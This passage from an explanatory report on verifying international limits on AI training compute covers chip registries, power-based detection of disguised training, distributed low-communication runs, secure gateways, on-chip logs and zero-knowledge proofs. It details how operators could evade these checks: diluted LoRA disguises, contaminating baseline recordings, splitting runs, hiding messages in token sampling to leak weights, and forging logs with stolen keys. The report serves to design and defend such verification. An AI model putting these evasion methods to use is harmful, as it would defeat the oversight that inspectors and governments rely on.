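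A better log could close part of this gap, but only for new chips. If chips could not keep running without receipts from a trusted server, as in the strictest version of Shavit's design, a smuggled chip would either be detected by the server or stop working. Receipts would not help with isolated data centres or with chips that lack the logging firmware.

### Following chips from the factory

The main remedy is a directory that lists every AI chip and its current owner. Shavit would have an international group of governments build it from the start of the supply chain, where there are few places to watch. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with small enough features. Inspectors could count each factory's output with video cameras on key machines, and find new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment, which prints the circuits.

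The factories send finished wafers to other companies, which cut them into chips and package them at many more sites. Shavit therefore proposes a chain of custody in which the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its buyer, the directory lists the buyer's name beside the chip's serial number. Owners then report each resale or broken chip, and the random inspections described earlier check whether the entries are still correct.

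To enforce a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the directory would have to be almost perfect. At 40 percent of rated speed, a 30-day run of that size needs about 9,600 H100s, or 0.02 percent of a world total of 44 million. A run as large as Grok 4's needs about 480,000, or 1.1 percent. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time, so tracking would have to improve a great deal to catch even the largest runs.

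Inspectors cannot rely on labels alone to identify chips. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a report that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already shipped to China and attached them to other equipment. Inspectors should therefore have each chip sign a fresh random number with its own key, because copying a label does not copy the key.

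CSET's researchers compared several ways to check where a chip is, including inspections by mail and video. Tavenner reports that only in-person inspections and "ping-based" checks met all their criteria. In a ping-based check, trusted servers measure how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back, which limits how far away the chip can be. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. But a chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so the inspector would know that it might be missing but have no clue to where it was.

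Records other than the chips' own logs can reveal missing chips. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted chips through university purchases and Southeast Asian shipping routes. Such work can expose a large smuggling operation, but would probably miss a few thousand chips in a trade worth billions.

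Many chips sold before logging begins could not keep a log, because they lack the necessary security features. If every AI chip sold from 2027 onwards kept a log and the world's computing power continued to grow 2.6-fold a year, the older chips' share of that power would fall to 38 percent after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. But their number would fall much more slowly, and together they could still perform thousands of runs of 10^25 FLOP each month. Shavit accepts that this unmonitored hardware sets a minimum size for the runs that his system can detect. A better log cannot lower that minimum, so owners would have to retire the old chips or inspectors would have to monitor them from outside.

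The system deliberately excludes consumer graphics cards. They exchange data with one another slowly, which makes large training runs inefficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* argues that most of these cards are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will have to widen the definition of an AI chip as algorithms improve.

### Chips with permission not to log

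Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for non-AI work, and others for teaching and small research projects. These exemptions would have to cover very few chips. If they covered 1 percent of the example's 100,000 chips, those 1,000 chips could perform a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days.

Shavit suggests restricting how research chips connect to one another, to keep them out of large runs. An inspector would need to confirm afterwards how the chips had been connected, but his design provides no way to do this. A better log could close much of this gap if exempt chips still saved occasional copies of their memory and code. The exemption would then only spare their owners from explaining every snapshot in advance.

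Chips that an operator declares for inference need no exemption, because a month of snapshots from the same part of a finished model should all match. The operator could train in short bursts between queries, but snapshots come at random times, so the same amount of training would leave about as many traces as if it were done all at once.

It may also be possible to stop inference chips from training together. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text, since 100,000 words a second take only about 5 megabits per second, but not the updates that chips exchange in ordinary training. One group of 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of rated speed, so an operator would have to combine at least seven groups to reach 10^25 FLOP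 in that time. MIRI favours going further and designing chips that cannot train at all. Some companies already sell chips that specialise in inference, but a determined state might still be able to train on them.

### Telling training from other work

If some chips do not record their weights, an inspector might still recognise training from its physical effects. Several teams have tested this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw and temperature. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current to a single H200 with an external probe, as Kimpson later did. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the readings of one power meter for a whole data centre.

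| Study | Ordinary workloads | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 percent accuracy in separating training from other work | As low as 43 percent accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 percent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48 to 88 percent detected; at least 98 percent with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96 percent of training runs detected | As little as 27 percent of five-minute readings, but at least 87 percent of runs over a day |

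The hardest disguise to detect, both for Rahman and Tajdari and for Gargiulo and Kulp, was a diluted form of LoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model alone. In the diluted form, the chip spends most of its time on inference and only occasionally updates the added weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule looks for the brief dip in power during each update.

Disguises also slow training down. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. In small-scale training, the strongest disguise against Kimpson and colleagues' method needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model. If the chips also kept weight snapshots, a longer run would leave more of them.

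Kimpson's method caught all 188 bursts of training he hid between periods of inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. But the method sets its alarm level from recordings of permitted work, which must contain no training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no false alarms. It still caught more than 99 percent of openly declared training, so testing it on that kind of training would not have exposed the problem. An inspector would therefore have to know exactly what a chip was doing during the recordings.

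False alarms would be common in a large fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that was not training, which would be roughly 3,000 chips in an honest fleet of 100,000. These methods are better for choosing which chips to examine than for proving a violation. Rahman and Tajdari's method also relies on readings that an operator's software could normally forge. A logging chip could remove this serious weakness by signing the readings, but that would not make a well-disguised training run easier to recognize.

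### One run in several pieces

An operator could divide a run instead of disguising it. It might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then start a second run of the same size from the result. Each run is below the limit of 10^25 FLOP, but the total is 1.8 × 10^25. The requirement that every run start from verifiably random weights blocks this. Rules that let developers build on existing models should count the computation from every stage. An inspector can use the log to do this if it also has records of the earlier stages. If the operator downloaded its starting model, the inspector needs a trustworthy compute figure from whoever trained it.

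Several operators could also contribute to one run, or a developer could split it among several cloud companies. Honest logs contain enough information to expose this, because the weights in each part of the run depend on updates from chips elsewhere, and the operator would have to account for those updates in its training transcript. But someone has to be able to combine the logs. If the companies answered to different governments, their inspectors would need a diplomatic agreement to share hashes and transcripts.

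### Training at distant sites

Ordinary training keeps all the chips in one place because they exchange updates after every step. Newer methods, called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that a connection of under 100 megabits a second, common in homes, could in theory be enough. Data-centre connections are thousands of times faster.

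Developers used the approach to train Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. The hardware spent 94.5 percent of its time computing instead of waiting for data, and the developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

Rahman used these results to simulate much larger runs. Each site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the largest group that could go unregistered under the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. The operator had up to two years. The table shows the cheapest arrangement for each size of run. Its last column gives the size of a well-planned run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

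| Size of run, in FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Efficiency falls sharply as the number of sites grows. The two-site run makes good use of about 78 percent of its computation, compared with 23 percent for 34 sites and 8 percent for 4,706. Some computation is wasted when updates from many copies of the model are combined. Each site's limited memory also forces the operator to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal.

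If the distant sites used registered chips, an inspector could detect the run from honest logs, even if the operator declared each site as a small, separate project. Whenever the sites combined their changes, the weights at each one would jump in a way that its declared data could not explain. An inspector who re-ran a segment containing one of these jumps would get weights that didn't match the logged ones.

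If the chips are unregistered, the inspector has to find the sites some other way. Limits on memory would help, and the proposed agreement also requires registration above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Rahman's 34-site arrangement uses GH200 chips, which have up to 144 gigabytes each, so a group of 16 could have about 2,300 gigabytes and would have to be registered. But an operator willing to pay more could use chips with less memory.

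Electricity use may reveal the sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a group of 16 H100s with cooling draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power at night. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a load anywhere near as steady as an AI site's. The Canadian utility BC Hydro cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 percent after it began comparing the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts each, about the same as a 16-chip AI site.

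A site could draw its power through a larger business's meter, and power data could then only narrow the search. Parshall finds that the physical inspections needed would often be comparable in number to the roughly 30,000 that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, already carries out each year. His estimates leave out sites that generate their own power.

Large distributed runs are much easier to catch than small ones because inspectors need to find only one site. Suppose each site independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery over the life of the run. Inspectors would then have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one site in a run with 4,706 sites, but only a 3 percent chance in a run with 34. Rahman warns that even after finding a site, they might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

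### When a small run is enough

All of this assumes that dangerous models require large training runs, which becomes less true as algorithms improve. Parshall's figure is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. Rahman's two small sites, with $1.6 million of hardware, could then train it, though they would need about two years.

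Inspectors could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would soon have too many inspections to manage. The estimate of 336 inspectors for the whole world was based on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold fell threefold each year while total computing power grew 2.6-fold, the world would need about 2,600 inspectors after one year and 20,000 after two.

Distillation is another shortcut. A developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model to imitate the answers. This training run can be far smaller than the one that produced the strong model. If it happens on logging chips, an inspector can examine the training data. But the strong model's weight log would look like ordinary inference, since its weights don't change as it answers. To detect distillation from the strong model's side, inspectors would need to know what the model produced and where the output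 went. The workload certificates that Baker and colleagues describe could record some of this, but would intrude more on customers' use of the model.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because generating the model's attempts at a task is inference. If generating them takes 80 percent of the computation in a run of 10^25 FLOP, an operator could do that part on chips declared for inference and perform only 2 × 10^24 FLOP of recognisable training elsewhere. A weight log would help here, because the generating chips need a new version of the model after each round of learning. Their snapshots would contain a long series of slightly different weights, which running an ordinary chatbot would not produce.

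Ansari warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. A model can also become more capable when it has more computing time to work on each answer. A log could measure that extra inference, but a rule that covered only training would not apply to it.

Shavit replies that monitoring may not have to catch every dangerous model. Society most needs time to adapt to models with new abilities, and these are more likely to come from the largest training runs. Logging only those runs could still delay the spread of a new ability while others prepared for it, for instance by fixing software flaws that a model with that ability could exploit.

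The delay this would create depends on how fast algorithms improve. A run the size of Grok 4's uses 50 times as much computation as a run of 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP could produce an equally capable model after about three and a half years. Under a strict agreement, progress might be slower because fewer people could experiment at scale. Rahman assumes efficiency would then grow by 50 percent a year, which would extend the delay to almost ten years. That might be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but it would be much less useful against a danger with no known defence.

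## Would evidence gathered outside the chip be better?

In Shavit's design, the AI chip logs its own work, so the log is only as trustworthy as a very complicated processor in the operator's possession. Other researchers would leave the chips unchanged and collect evidence with separate equipment, such as recorders on the network cables and meters on the power supply.

### The case for separate equipment

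Baker and colleagues attribute many of the security problems of on-chip logging to the need for the same chip to be both fast and trustworthy. Making it more secure might mean slowing it down, delaying its release or changing its suppliers, and customers pay for speed. One hardware security expert told them it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to accept that trade-off. A separate recorder avoids the conflict because it doesn't have to train models.

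Separate equipment also lets the operator keep its existing chips. If 4 million H100s had a flaw that no update could repair, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, far more than replacing recorders on cables.

Rival states would also find simple equipment easier to vet. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points to nuclear arms control. Researchers in that field have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything more complex than a very minimal chip. By that standard, rival states could not both trust an AI processor, but they might trust a device that only hashes data.

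Baker and colleagues also give the main argument for staying on the chip, which is that firmware there can read the code, data and weights directly. Equipment outside has to infer what happened from traces, which leaves room for error and deception. They therefore expect outside methods to work best when the inspector can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, probably early in an agreement. In the 100,000-chip example, the tolerated share would have to be very small, because the prohibited run needs only 0.32 percent of the fleet's annual capacity.

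### Hashing all the traffic at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It relies on network taps, devices that record or hash the data passing through a cable. The operator stores the traffic, and the inspector receives only hashes. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the data behind them to a trusted cluster, which re-runs the work and checks that it gives the same output.

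The gateway does three things to the traffic:

1. **Cleaning.** Each packet of data has a header, and the sender can fill some of its fields almost freely. An operator could use them to spell out a secret message, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers.
2. **Re-timing.** The gaps between packets could also carry a message, much like Morse code. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
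3. **Hashing.** The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the hashes to the inspector.

If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send a message, so the two sides choose them together in a digital coin flip. Each side's machine picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The machines then reveal both numbers and compare them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picks 1011 and the inspector picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

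Passive optical splitters mean that neither side has to trust the other's processors. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light goes down each. It has no electronics, and both sides can inspect it. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector's hashing processor sends. The operator recomputes the hashes and confirms that the processor is sending nothing else. The hashes then go through a re-timing device that the operator controls, in case the inspector's processor is hiding a signal in their timing. A second splitter lets the inspector's processor check that this device has not changed the hashes.

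Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 chips served customers at full speed all year, the operator could have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the operator sends each token separately in a 200-byte wrapper. Hashing tokens one at a time would be bad for privacy. A language model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the inspector could hash every one in advance and use the results to look up the model's output. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

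The gateway cannot remove signals hidden in a model's answers. A model usually chooses each token at random from several likely ones, and rounding differences mean that a re-run may not reproduce every choice. An operator could encode a message in the choices that rounding could change. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape after checking. At that rate, the example fleet could leak 20 megabits a second and export a one-terabyte model in under five days. Making inference exactly repeatable would almost eliminate this leak. An operator could still send signals by faking hardware failures, but even with 200,000 chips this would leak only about a kilobit a day.

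Even a perfect gateway would block only the export of results, not the computation itself. If the operator set aside 4,000 chips for a prohibited run, traffic at the boundary might fall by 4 percent, which could be mistaken for a normal dip in activity. The operator could then query the finished model inside the data centre. A 10,000-word answer compresses to roughly 20 kilobytes, which a leak of one kilobit a second would carry out in under three minutes. The same leak would take about 250 years to carry out a one-terabyte model. The model would also be ready to use as soon as the operator left the agreement.

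The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so someone has to guard against hidden radios, signals on the power lines and staff carrying drives out. Nobody has built the complete device. Its designers have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, and other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second.

### Re-running the work on site

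Cankaya's working paper adds the checks the gateway lacks. Its design puts taps around groups of servers and an auditing room inside the data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. The operator keeps a list of which hashes belong to which job.

To start an audit, the inspector sends a random selection of hashes through a one-way link, and the operator supplies the matching data. At least three small clusters then re-run the jobs and check whether they were lawful. The operator trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts yet another. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it contains as little information as possible.

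Re-running AI work quickly requires AI chips, which brings back the problem of trusting them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes pairing each AI chip with a small, simple computer that one party trusts. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, then compares the chip's output with that result. A rigged chip could not fake a match because it would not have the claimed result.

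Random checks work well, but only on jobs that left records. If an operator disguised a prohibited run as lawful work and it made up 0.32 percent of the records, 935 checks would have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one of its records.

The inspector could look for unrecorded work by issuing a "memory challenge". The operator fills a machine's memory with random data from the inspector, then has to quickly answer questions about it. If the data takes up all the memory, there is no room for a hidden model. A machine can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a slow answer suggests cheating. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory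 from its neighbour's.

Guards, cameras and radio sensors would watch for other ways to move data in or out, and filters and jammers would suppress them. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them.

The main weakness for verifying training is that training is harder to tap than inference. When a group of a few hundred chips answers queries, the heavy traffic stays inside the group and little more than text crosses its boundary. In a large training run, chips all over the cluster exchange updates. Inspectors could draw the boundary around the entire cluster, but they would learn little about what happened inside, or they could tap the internal cables. At 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could save only random samples.

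Internal taps would still be worth some effort, because the operator of a large prohibited run could hardly avoid them. A server with eight H100s, working at 40 percent of their rated speed, would take about 99 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the operator has to spread the run over many servers that exchange updates. The low-communication training methods described earlier would make these exchanges rarer and easier to disguise, but would not remove them.

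The harder task is interpreting what the taps record. Baker and colleagues propose that the taps sample both the data and the small programs that each chip receives. The inspector would re-run some of those programs, then check that all the samples fit the declared job and nothing else. The inspector could do this by working out what traffic the declared job should produce or by reconstructing the job from the traffic, but neither approach is a complete solution yet.

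Taps also need readable traffic. If the chips encrypt their messages to one another, as in the newest forms of confidential computing, the operator has to disclose the keys under controlled conditions or turn off the encryption.

### A guard processor beside each chip

The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put monitoring as close to the AI chip as possible without relying on the chip itself. A separate, secured processor would sit beside each chip, inside a protective enclosure, and check the data going in and out. Both sides could examine the processor's design, which would be much simpler than the AI chip's.

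The guard processor's position would determine which traffic it could monitor. On a server's network connection, it could monitor what the server exchanged with other servers but would miss traffic between chips in the same server. Baker and colleagues think this position is fairly practical because the connections are modular and have relatively open specifications. Tapping the links between individual chips would be much harder. NVIDIA's NVLink, for example, is proprietary and carries terabytes a second.

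A third place to gather evidence is between the AI processor and its memory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a proposal for a chiplet, a small piece of silicon inside the chip's package, that would monitor memory traffic. Large-scale training has to keep reading weights from memory and writing updated ones back, so the chiplet could collect much the same evidence as Shavit's firmware, even if the AI processor's own security had failed. This option comes closest to answering the objection that outside equipment can only infer what the chip is doing. But the manufacturer would have to build the chiplet into the package, so it couldn't monitor chips already in use. Inspectors would also need to check it for hidden circuits, although there would be less to check than on an AI chip.

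Early FlexHEG proposals would have had the guard processor block prohibited work as well as keep records. That could stop a violation before it happened, even in a hidden data centre. It would also give whoever controlled the approvals power over a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also describe a milder version in which the operator's own chips issue the licences and the inspector can only watch. For proof of lawful training, a guard processor that only records would be enough.

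### Checking the total with power meters

Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. They cannot read code or weights. They would mainly help measure the chips' total work for the compute accounting described earlier.

The simplest method needs meters only to show how long the chips were running. The inspector then calculates how much of that time the declared work explains:

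**chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. A small error in the assumed figure could leave room for prohibited training. If the inspector assumes 40 percent utilisation, the declared work might appear to fill the example fleet's entire year. But if the operator actually achieved 42 percent, it would have 1.7 million chip-days to spare. A prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP takes 115,700 chip-days at full speed and about 275,000 at 42 percent utilisation, so the operator could fit in six of them.

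If the inspector assumed a higher figure to be safe, such as 50 percent of the chips' peak speed, an honest operator that achieved 40 percent could explain only four-fifths of its chip time. Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent even with the time of day.

Another method estimates the number of operations from the electricity used. This requires knowing how much energy each operation takes, which depends on the number format, memory traffic, temperature and the chip's wear. The same reading might fit a large amount of one kind of work or a smaller amount of another, and a cheating operator would declare whichever suited it.

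A third method compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. The experiments described earlier suggest that this can detect ordinary training well, but works less well when the training is carefully disguised. An operator might also find a way to finish a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual power pattern.

Finer measurements reduce the errors but cost more. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each AI chip separately might require redesigning the servers to include a sensor for every chip. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

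Meters therefore provide a rough limit on undeclared work, and other evidence has to show that the declared work was real. Otherwise an operator could pad its declarations with calculations it never performed and use the time for undeclared work.

### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement might be that running a program on data and starting weights, each with a specified hash, produced the finished weights. The operator's computer turns the program into a large set of equations and proves that the operator has numbers satisfying all of them. The inspector checks a short proof without seeing the weights or data, and needs no trusted cluster.

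Producing the proof takes most of the computation. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. A proof of training also has to cover the updates to the weights. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning on a model of the same size, and that step changed only the small set of weights that LoRA adds.

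*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each LoRA step and a final proof that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The result calls for some caution because much of the paper's survey of earlier work covers unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. In any case, a large training run takes around 100,000 steps and, unlike LoRA, updates every weight.

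One estimate put the overhead of proving a whole training run at about 500,000 times the original computation. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the example fleet would need almost 1,600 years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued in June 2026 that a different approach could avoid this cost. They would prove only randomly chosen parts of a run and tie them to evidence from network taps:

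1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer of the network, at every step. Meanwhile, taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The inspector picks a step and some values at random. The operator repeats the relevant calculations and proves that the values follow from the published procedure and match both sets of hashes.
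4. Each proof also updates a running total of the FLOP used. If the total exceeds the declared limit, the operator cannot produce a valid proof.

The taps are essential because the operator makes all the other hashes itself. Without outside evidence, it could record a consistent set of calculations for a run that never took place.

Earlier systems replaced the chip's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chip had performed. The new proofs would reproduce the chip's own rounding. That requires training to be exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the operator's overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight H100s training a model with 7 billion weights, and longer passages of text caused larger slowdowns. They estimate a total overhead of 2 to 10 percent for a model with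 405 billion weights.

They estimate that proving one full step of such a run would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. They therefore suggest proving ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller pieces, which would cost around $326,000.

Sampling weakens the guarantee because it can miss rare errors. A check of 4,605 values almost always finds an error that affects 1 percent of them, but misses one that affects 0.01 percent about 63 percent of the time. A run of this size might also suffer 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, and an inspector could not tell a single such error from a deliberate change.

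Much of the design is still untested. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation with the chip's real arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million weights. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It therefore leaves out much of the training that leading developers do. If these problems can be solved, the approach would work with existing chips, whereas its designers think custom verification chips would take six to ten years.

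### A lawful run does not rule out another

An operator could train an approved model on 96,000 chips and produce a flawless zero-knowledge proof of the entire run. The proof would not show whether the operator's other 4,000 chips spent the month training the prohibited model, or whether a second job alternated with the first on the same chips. Re-running a transcript has the same limit, since both methods test only the work that the operator chose to declare.

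To rule out another run, the inspector has to account for the chips' remaining time. Internal taps would help most, as long as they cover every link between servers and the inspector can explain all the traffic. Power meters can also help, but their margin of error is larger than the prohibited run in the example. On-chip logs address this more directly, because every chip is supposed to take snapshots whether or not the operator declares a job.

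### Comparing and combining the options

The table describes each option as its designers intend it to work. None can detect chips the inspector does not know about, except versions of FlexHEG that block prohibited work.

| Option | Completeness on known chips | What the inspector must trust | Retrofit | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip log | High, if the logging stays on | The AI chip, its maker and its keys | Partial, through firmware updates | Only hashes leave until an audit | Low, unless chips need replacing |
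| Secure gateway | Low, since it sees only traffic that crosses the boundary | Its own hashing processor, and guards at the boundary | Yes | Only hashes leave until an audit | Storage under 1 percent of the data centre's cost |
| Cankaya's wider design | Medium; high if internal taps work | Its own simple computers, and physical monitoring | Yes | Data stays in the building, but audit machines read it | Target of under 10 percent of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1 percent |
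| FlexHEG | High beside the memory, lower on the network | The guard processor and its enclosure | Perhaps on the network; no beside the memory | The guard processor handles secret data | New hardware for every chip or server |
| Analogue sensors | Rough; could miss several runs | The sensors, and a search for hidden power supplies | Yes | Very little leaves | Low per building, high per chip |
| Zero-knowledge proofs with taps | High for the declared run; other runs only through the taps | The mathematics and the taps | Yes, with new training software | Strongest, since only proofs and hashes leave | Estimated at 2 to 10 percent of training cost |

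On-chip logs and internal taps together look like the best way to check training on known chips. An operator that stole the chips' signing keys could write a month of false log entries, but it would also have to send false traffic over the network cables or defeat the taps, which would come from different suppliers. If forged logs escaped detection 10 percent of the time and the taps independently missed 20 percent of violations, only 2 percent would escape both.

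Power meters add a third kind of evidence, which is particularly useful for checking claims that chips were off. A gateway is less useful against secret training, but it makes the resulting model harder to take away.

These checks are independent only where they do not share a weak point. If the logs and the taps send their evidence to the same trusted cluster, someone who compromised it could defeat both. A false training transcript that survived re-running might also satisfy both. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the cluster, at least for the parts of a run that they cover. All the options also rely on the same register of chips. Better monitoring of known clusters would not raise the inspectors' 30 percent chance of finding a hidden one in the earlier example.

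People may be the best independent source of evidence about hidden clusters, because a large data centre needs many people to build, supply and run it. Baker and colleagues propose that operators regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspector controls, for private visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. A government might still limit the secret to a few loyal staff, but stolen signing keys would not help it keep staff quiet.

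## How near is such logging to use, and who would accept it?

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start almost immediately, since governments have long used both. Technical evidence will take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating operator could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Even then, chipmakers, operators and states would have to agree to use the equipment.

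### What exists and what is still a design

Several parts of a logging system are already on sale, including secure boot, attestation and confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in pilot safety tests, but their makers did not design them to withstand attacks by the chip's owner.

NVIDIA also has a free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as the fleet in the earlier example. It tracks the chips' health and verifies their location, identity and integrity. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. None of the functions that Martin lists would record what a chip is training.

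Researchers have built prototypes that record training, including one by Jin and colleagues and another by Liu and Sharma. In both, the party doing the training runs the recording software. The core of Shavit's proposal is to take random snapshots from firmware that the owner cannot switch off, and none of the prototypes described so far does this. The earlier cost figures for his snapshots are calculations, not measurements.

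The arrangements between states are also still proposals. Scher and Thiergart include mutually trusted data centres among the projects that have to start early, because an agreement could not be delayed until they were ready.

### Timetables

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates of how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to develop:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time |
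|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognising approved work from power use and similar readings | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| FlexHEG devices | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The last row is the closest to weight logging, because Scher and Thiergart's version of FlexHEG includes saving snapshots of a chip's memory. They thought that a separate secure processor, enclosed with an existing chip, could be ready for retrofitting in less than two years. Building the same security into the AI chip itself might take three to five years. Both estimates cover development time and assume strong political support, so the devices are not necessarily any closer now, two years after the estimates were made.

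An agreement that could not wait for such logging would have to rely on more intrusive methods, such as having inspectors read the code running on the chips. This requires hardly any new technology, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a government in an AI race might guard its code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

New circuits also have to fit the chipmakers' schedules. NVIDIA's recent generations have come about two years apart, with Hopper (which includes the H100) in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Engineers settle a chip's main features long before it ships, so 2028 would be an optimistic date for a circuit that governments agreed on at the end of 2026. If every new AI chip had the circuit from the start of 2028, older chips would still provide 15 percent of the world's computing power at the start of 2030, assuming the growth rate used earlier.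 If the circuit missed one generation, older chips' share would not fall to that level until 2032.

A firmware update could reach suitable existing chips much sooner, but it could not repair flaws in their hardware.

### The cost of not waiting

Replacing insecure chips early would be very expensive, though the loss would be less than the $120 billion calculated earlier for four million H100s if the chips had already been used for some time. If they last five years and the owner replaces them halfway through, the loss is about half that, or $60 billion.

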